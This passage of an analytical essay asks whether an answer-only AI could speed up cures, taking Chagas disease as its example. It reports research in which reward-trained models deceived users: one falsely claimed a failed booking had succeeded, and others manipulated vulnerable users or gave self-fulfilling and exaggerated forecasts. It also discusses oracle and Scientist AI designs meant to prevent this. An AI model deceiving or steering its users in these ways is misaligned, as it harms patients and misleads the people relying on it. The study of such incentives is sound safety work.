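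In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery by itself. A research group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, much of the discovery was already in the scientists' question. An enzyme system is also a long way from a treatment, although one can eventually become important in medicine, as CRISPR did.

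The argument over credit affects the sufficiency premise less than it affects Anthropic's reputation. The premise requires only that answers and human work together produce a cure, and the human work can include four years of study before the question is asked. But the argument does matter for estimating how much the system would speed up science. If useful answers mostly come when experts have nearly solved a problem, the system may save them months at the end of a project and do little for a disease nobody understands.

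These cases are also selected for success, because the companies and laboratories that build such systems announce the answers that worked and seldom publish how many failed in testing. The fuller industry figures on AI-enabled drug programmes show an advantage in Phase I that had disappeared by Phase II. The cases support the modest claim that answers can produce good candidates for treatments, but none has yet led to a finished cure, which would be better evidence that answers are enough.

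### Following the instructions

A correct protocol is useless to someone who can't carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory. They wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous work with viruses, so they chose tasks that modelled parts of that work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025.

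Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but that could also have been chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was therefore too small to rule out either a substantial benefit or a modest harm.

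The people who would develop a drug are professionals. The members of the Chagas team can already grow cells and handle mice, but they lack a good molecule. The trial is better evidence about what happens when AI's answers reach people without training, for example in a country with few experienced laboratories. There, answers and human work might not be enough to produce a cure, even if the answers were excellent. Newer models may also explain procedures better than those in the trial, which are now more than a year old.

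Laboratory workers are also hard to replace because of their manual skill. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, which demands many small decisions based on faint signals. Machines can fill test tubes and move plates, but handling a struggling mouse pup is much harder. For this kind of work, an AI that only answers questions is at little disadvantage, because a more autonomous AI would also need people in the laboratory.

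Even a skilled team can test only a limited number of ideas. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that ideas will soon cost almost nothing, while testing them will stay expensive. They cite evidence that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Patients are also scarce, and the more narrowly AI targets each treatment, the fewer people are eligible for its trial and the longer enrolment takes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI would just move the backlog to laboratory testing unless the way science is organised changes.

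An answer-only AI could reduce the backlog by ranking its suggestions well. Suppose it offers 1,000 ideas, ten of which are right, and the laboratory can test 20. If the team chose at random, it would expect to find 0.2 correct ideas, or one for every five rounds of testing. If correct ideas were ten times as common in the system's top 20, the team would expect to find two. It would need ten laboratories to find as many by choosing at random, but relying on the ranking means the system would do most of the choosing.

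### The cost of keeping people in the loop

In a closed-loop laboratory, the AI doesn't have to wait for people between experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a system that has to reason over days or months, test its hypotheses in laboratories and clinics, and learn from results that arrive late, contain errors and settle only part of the question. AI has done well in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proposed solution almost immediately and at negligible cost. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly says in Demsas's article that language models are good at tasks whose results people can verify, but that curing cancer involves many tasks whose results they can't.

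In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model's task was to lower the cost of making a protein using the contents of cells instead of living cells. It designed mixtures of ingredients, machines tested them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. People still handled some supplies and improved the procedures.

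This task suits a closed loop unusually well because a machine can measure a mixture's protein yield within hours, the cost is easy to calculate, and a bad mixture harms nobody. The work involved only one protein, and cheaper protein is useful to researchers but is not itself a treatment. The result shows that AI can direct a long series of physical experiments, but it is weak evidence of how well AI would do when the measurement is slow or disputed.

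The table illustrates how much time a medical project would lose by leaving the AI out of the laboratory, assuming the project needs 30 rounds of experiments before human trials. Each round takes three weeks if people do everything and three days in a closed loop. In a third arrangement, machines do the physical work but wait a day for a scientist to approve each round. The last two columns add the same time for human trials to every arrangement, first the ten-year median for clinical development and then the one year that Amodei hopes for.

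| Arrangement | One round | 30 rounds | With ten years of trials | With one year of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the experiments | 21 days | 21 months | 11 years 9 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Machines do them after a scientist approves | 4 days | 4 months | 10 years 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Closed loop | 3 days | 3 months | 10 years 3 months | 1 year 3 months |

The closed loop is seven times as fast in the laboratory, but with today's trials it shortens the whole project by only about 13%. If trials took one year, it would shorten the project by more than half. The more accurate Amodei's predictions turn out to be, the larger the share of project time that would be lost by having people do the laboratory work.

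Nearly all of that saving comes from the machines' speed, however, since requiring a scientist's daily approval adds only one month to the closed loop over the whole project. A laboratory could automate the pipetting and still have a person read each proposal, with the power to refuse it. Zitnik describes a similar arrangement in which scientists choose the experiments and the AI records which result belongs to which hypothesis. This would be a good compromise as long as the scientist has time to understand each proposal. If a single round has thousands of mixtures, she might check only the general plan.

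A faster laboratory could also use the time it saves to learn more. In the 21 months people need for 30 rounds, the closed loop could complete about 210. If the extra rounds led to a better drug, they might save far more time than the table shows, since each failed trial can waste years. But these rounds would use cells or animals, and Javorsky reports that 97% of cures in mice fail in humans. Running seven times as many experiments on a misleading model of the disease could produce a drug that works very well in mice but fails in humans. Tomašev and colleagues have a related worry about simulations, because autonomous systems are good at finding solutions that score well without achieving the real aim.

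For diseases that progress slowly, people working from an AI's answers could, for now, probably find a cure about as quickly as an AI that ran the laboratory itself, because trials take most of the time either way. This seems less likely for fast research with cheap, reliable measurements, such as improving an enzyme or a manufacturing process. Even there, most of the delay disappears if machines do the work and people keep the right to approve it.

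### Whether invention needs a goal

Another objection is that an AI without goals could not produce good enough answers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and others argue that real invention needs goal-directed trial and error in thought. Someone facing an unsolved problem tries an approach, senses that it won't work, works on an easier problem, and returns to the original with what she has learned. She chooses each thought because she expects it to help. A system that has only learned to predict human writing can imitate and recombine the results of this process, but it has no explanation of an undiscovered cure to imitate, because nobody has written one. To find such a cure, the system would have to choose its thoughts by whether they bring it closer to a solution, which means pursuing a goal.

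Yudkowsky began his argument against tool AI with a similar claim about plans. Byrnes's version also applies to thinking, so it is a problem even for a system that never recommends actions. If Byrnes is right, developers could not remove the system's goal without also removing its inventiveness.

Recent practice gives the argument some support. Since 2024, developers have trained language models to work through problems at length by rewarding them for reaching correct solutions, and this has greatly improved their mathematics. But the medical cases don't clearly require invention in this strong sense. Ripasudil was an existing drug, and the co-scientist's suggestions for leukaemia and liver fibrosis also drew on known compounds. An AI that only connected known facts could still produce many useful treatments, and Amodei suspects that hundreds of discoveries could already be made this way.

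Supporters of answer-only AI can also accept that invention needs a search with a goal, but reply that developers can confine the search to a question. A chess program examines millions of positions to win. Its scoring rule covers only the positions on the board, so nothing in its search favors distracting its opponent or asking for a faster computer. Similarly, a system could spend a fixed amount of computing time searching for a molecule that fits the parasite's enzyme, using a score that depends only on the molecule. When the time ran out, it would report the best molecule it had found and stop. Its goal during the search would concern the molecule's shape, not what people later did with it.

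This works best when a computer can calculate the score. In medicine, the score that matters is whether patients get better, and no program can calculate that. The developers could use a substitute, such as how tightly the molecule is predicted to bind to the enzyme, and accept that some molecules will score well only because the substitute is flawed. Or they could let the search use real experiments, but it would then take months and depend on what people do between rounds. They could limit this by treating each round as a separate question. The Chagas team would supply all the results so far and ask which experiment would best show whether the molecule blocks the enzyme. The score would cover only the information expected from that experiment, so the system might miss one that reveals little itself but makes a much better experiment possible later.

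Confinement also relies on someone asking the right question. For 25 years, biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR without asking what else they could do with it, so an AI confined to their questions might not have told them. They could have asked more broadly which known mechanisms in nature would make useful medical tools, but a question that broad is hard to score on the answer alone, because "useful" depends on what people do with the tool. A system searching for the most useful answer would have to predict how people would react to it, so its search would no longer be confined to the biology.

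## How a system rewarded for its answers could come to steer its users

Whether a system has a stake in the outcome depends largely on how developers train it. When they train by reward, a person or program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the score depends on what happens after someone reads the answer, an answer that changes what the reader does may score better than one that only informs her. Training would then make steering more common, even if nobody gave the system a goal and it never wanted anything in the way a person does.

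The first stage of a language model's training carries little of this risk, because the model learns to predict text that people have already written, and its predictions can't alter that text. The risk comes from rewards that depend on how readers respond or on later events. A medical system, for example, might be rewarded for users' approval, accurate forecasts or patients' health.

### Reward for approval

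The Chagas team could rate each answer soon after reading it, but the effect on patients' hearts might take years to appear. A hopeful answer that leaves out the heart risk would probably please the team more than a complete one and so earn a better rating. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that systems trained on human feedback probably have an incentive to win approval "by any means possible", unless something else constrains them.

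Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on a small language model. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the first model on those ratings. In one set of conversations, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was claiming that the booking had succeeded or suggesting that the trip might be a bad idea.

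Another set was closer to medical advice. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided and returned to the conversation. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and far more users went ahead. Training had in effect rewarded the model for what people did outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, and they picked situations where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows that training on user approval can teach a model to steer people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

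The researchers also simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and manipulate them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A test on typical users would probably have missed the problem. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the manipulation but improved the model's results on safety tests. Having another AI remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

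### Reward for accuracy

Developers could ignore what users think and score the system's forecasts against what happens. A common score is the squared error. If the system gives a trial a 0.7 chance and the trial succeeds, which counts as 1, the error is 0.3² = 0.09. If the system announces *p* and the true chance is *q*, the expected squared error is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is the penalty for announcing the wrong number. The second comes from the event's uncertainty and is largest when the chance is 0.5. A forecaster who can't influence the event can reduce only the first part, so she does best by announcing her real estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if it has this property. Most of the theory assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*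 (2025), which cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption explicitly.

Many medical forecasts break this assumption because they are performative, meaning that they change the chance of the event they predict once people read them. Some performative predictions become less likely to come true, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down another road, and others become more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that in medicine, changing the outcome is often the purpose of a prediction, because doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

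The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied that at least one forecast will remain correct after publication, provided that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. But there may be several such forecasts, and one can score higher for accuracy than the others for reasons unrelated to patients.

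Suppose the Chagas drug is about to enter a trial and the system publishes a forecast of the trial's chance of success. If the forecast is below 0.5, some funders leave, the trial enrolls too few patients, and its chance of success is 0.1. Otherwise the funders stay and the chance is 0.8.

| Forecast announced | Chance of success afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
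| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Either forecast, 0.1 or 0.8, would come true if announced, so both are honest. But 0.1 has the smaller error, so a system rewarded for accuracy announces 0.1, the funders leave, and the trial very likely fails. An auditor checking a hundred such forecasts would find that about ten of the trials had succeeded, as forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that developers can always find predictions that shape events and still pass strict tests of validity, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable.

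The score in this example favours whichever outcome is easier to predict. If the funders' support raised the chance of success to 0.95, the error would fall to about 0.05 and the system would predict success. But in drug development it is much easier to make failure nearly certain than success, because funders can end almost any trial by withdrawing, while no amount of money guarantees that a drug works. Rewarding accuracy would therefore tend to make the system too pessimistic about the drugs that need support.

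The score can also favour a false forecast. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the trial's real chance of success, because confidence attracts better hospitals, and the only accurate forecast is 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.24. Announcing 1.0 raises the real chance to 0.8 and gives an expected error of 0.20, so the system scores better by claiming that success is certain, even though one such trial in five will fail. The exaggeration adds a little error, but making the trial easier to predict removes more.

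In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that when a forecast can influence what it predicts, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never the honest one. This holds under fairly mild assumptions, unless the best forecast is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In their small simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. When there are only two possible outcomes, some scoring rules bring the best forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes. But those rules have to penalise the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and where several forecasts would come true, they still favour the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts that close to honesty.

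Their more practical suggestion is to change the training rather than the score. Developers would record what happened after a forecast, treat that result as fixed, and move the next forecast towards it. The system would get no reward for changing the result. In the Chagas example, training that began with a forecast of 0.3 would see trials succeed a tenth of the time and settle on 0.1, while training that began at 0.6 would settle on 0.8. Both runs would end with an honest forecast, and neither would select that forecast for making the result easy to predict. But the starting point, which may be accidental, would decide whether the drug keeps its funders. Consequence-invariant training generalizes this approach by never rewarding or selecting a system for what its answers cause in the world.

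An accuracy reward causes another problem when people use forecasts to choose between options. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 finding by Othman and Sandholm that an expert may then gain by misreporting. Suppose drug A has a 0.5 chance of working and drug B a 0.05 chance, and the team will test only the drug with the higher forecast. If the system reports both chances correctly, the team tests A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it gives A a chance of 0.01 and reports B correctly, the team tests B and the expected squared error is less than 0.05. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because nobody tests A. The team could remove the incentive by sometimes choosing at random and giving extra weight to the scores from drugs it rarely picks. A false forecast for A would then lower the system's reward as much, on average, as a false forecast for B, but the team would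 have to use some of its trials on drugs it expects to fail.

None of this applies to a question whose answer doesn't depend on what people believe. Whether a molecule blocks the parasite's enzyme, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone has announced. For laboratory questions like this, rewarding accuracy is fairly safe as long as someone checks every answer and the score for one answer doesn't depend on later ones. It is much less safe for questions about trials, funding or patients' behaviour.

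### Reward for results in patients

An accurate forecast can harm patients even when the system has no incentive to steer anyone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help.

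Suppose that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months when everyone received treatment. After the change, survival in the fast group falls to 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, and the hospital might take this as a sign of success. Conversely, if a model warns of heart attacks and doctors prevent them, its forecasts become less accurate even though it has helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, in a simple setting, that if a model's probabilities match events both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and so was useless for their decisions.

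Rewarding the system for patients' health would fix the radiotherapy example, because advice to treat the fast-growing tumours would score higher. It would also stop the system from understating a promising trial's chances. But it would remove the reason to report the true probability. Any forecast of 0.5 or more keeps the Chagas trial's funders, so 0.8 and 0.99 score equally well, and if a higher forecast attracted even slightly more money, 0.99 would score better. The reward would favour the same exaggeration if the drug had only a poor chance, as long as abandoning the trial would lower the system's reward more than a failed trial would.

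The system could also raise its score by misleading patients for their own good. Suppose a treatment takes two months, is unpleasant, and prevents heart damage in one in five people who finish it. If the system tells patients this, 50 out of 100 finish and 10 benefit. If it says the treatment nearly always works, 80 finish and 16 benefit. The false answer scores 60% higher, and by this measure it is better for patients. But people who endured two months of side effects because of a false promise did not give informed consent, and they would have good reason to distrust the system's next answer.

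The more serious danger is that somebody has to decide which results count and for how long. If the reward depends on heart function after two years, a drug that works quickly but causes cancer after fifteen years scores better than a slightly weaker drug that doesn't cause cancer. If the reward depends on the average result among treated patients, the system can raise the average by advising doctors not to treat the sickest. Drexler's proposal to score advice as if people were certain to follow it removes the reward for persuasion, but doesn't correct a measure that leaves out late harms.

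### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A different approach is to choose rewards that the system cannot increase by influencing people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for such rewards in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed, as a worst case, that the system would do whatever earned the highest reward and would be clever enough to work out what that was.

They called their first design the counterfactual oracle. Every time someone asks a question, there is a small random chance that nobody will see the answer. On those occasions, an automatic process stores the answer, waits for the event and scores the forecast. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens. The reward is therefore

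*R* = *I* × *S*,

where *I* is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does, and *S* is a proper score. The only answers that count are those that could not have influenced anyone.

Suppose the Chagas trial has a 0.6 chance of success when the funders see no forecast, and the system hides one answer in a hundred. If it announces *p* and *S* is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

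−0.01 × [(*p* − 0.6)² + 0.24].

This is highest at *p* = 0.6, where it is −0.0024, so the system announces 0.6 and the funders stay. Announcing 0.8 would give −0.0028, and announcing 0.1, the pessimistic forecast that scored best under the ordinary accuracy reward, would give −0.0049.

However, the trial's chance is now 0.8, so the forecast is wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap between forecast and outcome in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast pushed a company's profit towards the forecast and slightly above it. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. After training, the network's errors on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its errors on published ones did not.

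Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw, because anyone who reads the forecast knows that its premise is false. He suggests that the system give a range set by a fixed rule, so that it does not choose among several forecasts that would all come true. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the chance if people get no answer. The other end is the number they would reach if they kept reading the forecast and asking again until it stopped changing. In the Chagas example the range is 0.6 to 0.8, which gives the funders more information than either number alone.

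An answer can still do harm under either design. If the trial's chance without a forecast were 0.4, the counterfactual oracle would announce 0.4, the funders would leave, and the chance would drop to 0.1. Heitzig's design would give a range of 0.1 to 0.4, which would have the same effect if the funders took it as bad news. Heitzig accepts this, since people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. The system no longer picks the outcome, but someone still has to consider what publishing the forecast will do.

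The counterfactual oracle suits forecasts because the event usually happens whether or not anyone reads the prediction. Companies run thousands of trials anyway, and the team would lose little by hiding the forecast for one in a hundred, although the scores might take years to arrive. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone still tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The team also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then base its forecast on people having read the second one's answer.

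This scheme doesn't work for new inventions. If the team asks for a molecule that will cure Chagas disease and nobody reads the answer, nobody makes the molecule and there is no result to score. The developers could have machines make and test it without showing it to anyone, but then the answer would affect the world through the machines, and the incentive problem would return. A computer simulation could score the molecule instead, if one existed that could predict what a drug does in patients. For now, the design could help the Chagas team decide whether to fund a molecule that chemists have already made, but it couldn't invent one.

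### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system to a list of acceptable answers written by people. The system picks one, and people read it, act on it and reward the system based on the result. The system could still get more reward by steering people, but choosing from a fixed list gives it little ability to do so.

The amount of information in an answer is a rough measure of how much room the system has to steer its users. Picking one of 4,000 approved drugs takes about 12 bits, because 12 yes-or-no choices can distinguish 4,096 possibilities. Specifying a new protein with 300 residues, the links in its chain, takes about 1,300 bits, because each residue can be any of 20 amino acids, which is about 4.3 bits. Doctors know even the worst of the approved drugs, but nobody has any experience with most of the proteins the system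 could describe.

This design suits the search for new uses of old drugs, the kind of search that led Robin, FutureHouse's system, to ripasudil. To judge success fairly, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing the system's choice with a random one from the same list. The Chagas team could give both drugs to infected mice and reward the system according to how much better its choice worked. The mice don't know which drug the system recommended, and if the people who measure the results don't know either, they can't favour it.

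The choice of question matters as much as the list of possible answers. If the team asks which drug doctors will prescribe most for Chagas disease next year, publishing the answer could make that drug the most prescribed, so the system would be deciding the outcome instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people have read it. They also require the reward for each answer to be final before the next question is asked. Otherwise the system could give a poor answer now to bring about a later question that earns it more reward.

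Short answers lose their advantage when people join them together. A team could get the full sequence of a new protein by asking 1,300 yes-or-no questions, and the result would be no safer than if the system had given the sequence all at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a smaller case, in which two systems each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. The systems gain nothing by cooperating if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if people can check only the whole answer, two harmless halves could combine into something harmful. Proteins are like the second case, because a laboratory usually can't tell from the first 150 residues whether the finished protein will be a good drug.

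### How well AI can persuade people

An incentive to steer users matters more if the system is good at steering them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Most conversations lasted about 15 minutes. The researchers compared each group's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated to politics.

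| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI, studied their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written at each point, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased average donations by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat, while talking to the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

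The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the study measures their ability to change people's minds and gives no evidence that they would try to without being asked. The experiment by Williams and colleagues is better evidence on that question, because the rewards led the model to manipulate its users. But those users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would have manipulated real people.

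Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuasion tracked the total number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to notice false claims, since the share of false claims they read had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

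This somewhat supports keeping answers short, although an AI limited to short messages still matched some of the best debaters in the world. The Chagas team still needs a full rationale to find its weak points, but a rationale with 37 claims may convince the team because there are so many. A scientist can look up claims that a participant in a 14-minute chat has to judge on the spot, and she can test some of them in mice. She has less protection against a misleading claim about something no quick experiment can measure, such as the risk of cancer years after treatment.

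The effects also faded. When the researchers asked participants about the policy proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation about four and a half months later. These participants were strangers to their partners and had usually discussed each topic only once. A laboratory director who consulted the system every working morning would have about 250 conversations with it a year, and nobody has yet measured whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

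## Scientist AI, a predictor trained without a stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke kept the reward and limited what a system could gain by influencing people. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to train a system, Scientist AI, that never gets a reward for anything that happens after it answers. He founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to build it. Bengio and colleagues made the case for it in a 2025 proposal that had no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a formal design, a list of training requirements and a mathematical bound on the risk.

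They blame training that rewards a model for winning approval, and also the earlier stage, in which a language model learns to continue human writing. That writing is full of people pursuing goals, protecting themselves and deceiving each other, so the model can pick up goals that nobody specified. Their alternative centres on a Predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

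### From trial reports to a probability

Suppose the Chagas team asks whether an existing drug, drug A, slows the loss of heart function. The manufacturer has issued a press release claiming it does.

An ordinary language model would train on the press release as it stands. Scientist AI would train on a record that the manufacturer made this claim, with the date and place of publication. This record, which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act, can be true even if the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results count as facts, and nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise treats "Red is the best color" as a record of somebody's preference.

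For every claim, the system must also consider a hidden statement that may be true or false, in this case "drug A slows the loss of heart function". Nobody can directly observe whether this statement is true, but if it is, that would help explain why the manufacturer made the claim. Other possible explanations are that the trial was small and got a good result by chance, or that the company published only its best result. A single hidden statement can help explain press releases, journal articles and heart scans from many countries, so a model that includes it can account for them more compactly than one that memorises each one separately.

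Training then moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after taking the evidence into account. The calculation begins with a prior, a spread of belief over many possible models of how the world works, with more weight on the simpler ones. Each record shifts that weight towards the models that explain it best. For one hidden statement, the rule is

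odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if the statement is true ÷ chance of the record if it is false).

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any report, drug A has a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9. The manufacturer then issues a press release saying that the drug works. The chance of such a release is 90% if the drug works and 30% if it doesn't, since companies often publish flattering results, so the odds rise to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A university group then reports the same benefit from its own trial. That report is eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so the odds become 8 to 3, or about 73%. If the second article had only repeated the press release, it would have been equally likely whether or not the drug works, and the probability would have stayed at 25%. Recording the source matters because, in either case, a model trained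 only to continue text would have seen two articles saying that the drug works.

No computer could calculate the posterior exactly for so many statements, so the Predictor approximates it. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that developers could still train it with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network, but with a different target. The training score is zero only when every answer matches the posterior, and pleasing the reader does not improve the score.

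A second trained component, the Explainer, supplies reasons. It proposes hidden statements that might bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. For drug A, the Explainer might propose "the drug reduces scarring of the heart muscle". If the Predictor gives this an 80% chance, and gives the drug a 90% chance of slowing heart damage if it reduces scarring and 5% otherwise, the answer is

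0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

The team now has the 73% figure and knows to check for scarring. The system can average over several such explanations. Training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion, so attaching a plausible story to an unrelated number would make the Predictor less accurate. This ties the explanation to the prediction, although its parts could still all be wrong in a consistent way.

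### When the system withholds an answer

Ordinary software, called the Scaffold, stands between the Predictor and the team. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event is if the team gets the answer, and how likely it is if the team gets nothing. The designers specify the event in advance. If the two chances are *p*₁ and *p*₀, the Scaffold withholds the answer when

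log[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a threshold the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues call this check the Guardrail. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, but puts the chance that releasing this figure would cause harm at 30%. The user sees only the word "noprediction".

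When both risks are small, the score depends mostly on their ratio. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 3% scores about 1.1, and so does one that raises it from 0.01% to 0.03%, though the first adds a hundred times as much risk. Designers would have to allow for this when they choose the event and the threshold.

Medicine also makes it harder to assume, as Bengio and colleagues do, that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They say that cases where withholding carries its own risk need separate analysis. If the harmful event is defined as "patients die from the treatment", the Guardrail does not count patients who die of Chagas disease because the team never got an answer. The designers could count deaths from any cause, but the Predictor would then have to estimate how many lives a drug would save before anyone had tried it.

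The Guardrail might catch a danger the team forgot to ask about. If the Predictor predicts that the 73% figure will lead doctors to prescribe drug A, and that some of their patients will die of a disturbed heart rhythm, the Scaffold may withhold the figure. But the team would get no answer and no warning, and would still have to think to ask about heart rhythm.

The Scaffold also handles forecasts that change what they predict. The 2025 proposal suggested forecasting for an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, which has the same drawback as the counterfactual oracle. In the 2026 design, the Scaffold estimates what would happen if it released a given number, and searches for numbers that would still be accurate after release. In the Chagas trial example, both 0.1 and 0.8 qualify. The Scaffold must choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit,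 such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. Somebody still decides, through that rule, whether the trial keeps its funders, but the decision is in writing instead of hidden in the network.

### Where a new drug idea would come from

The Predictor can estimate whether a particular molecule blocks the parasite's enzyme, but a person or another program has to describe the molecule first. The Explainer could help identify the target, because "the parasite cannot live without this enzyme" is the kind of statement that explains laboratory results. The team could propose molecules itself, or the Scaffold could run a search in which one program generates candidates, the Predictor scores them and the Scaffold keeps the best.

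Bengio and colleagues put any goal-directed work, including any that creative thought may require, into Scaffold code that people can read and audit. This partly answers Byrnes's argument that invention needs a goal, because the search would have a goal without the Predictor having one. But they acknowledge that if the program that generates candidates is itself an agent, the whole system may be one too.

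A large search also demands more accuracy from the Predictor. The argument for its accuracy covers the usual mix of questions and allows for overconfidence on rare ones, which a search can find. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 really works, and the Predictor wrongly gives one in 10,000 a very high score. A search through a million molecules would turn up about 100 false positives and at most ten real drugs. The team could remove most of the false positives with a cheap laboratory test, but it would have more trouble if the search also selected molecules whose late side effects the Predictor underestimates.

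### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Consequence-invariant training rules out rewarding or selecting a system for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues include effects that developers expect but haven't observed. The rule covers the training score, how each update changes the network, and the choice of which version to keep.

| Practice | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that doctors rate highly | No | The reward depends on how readers react |
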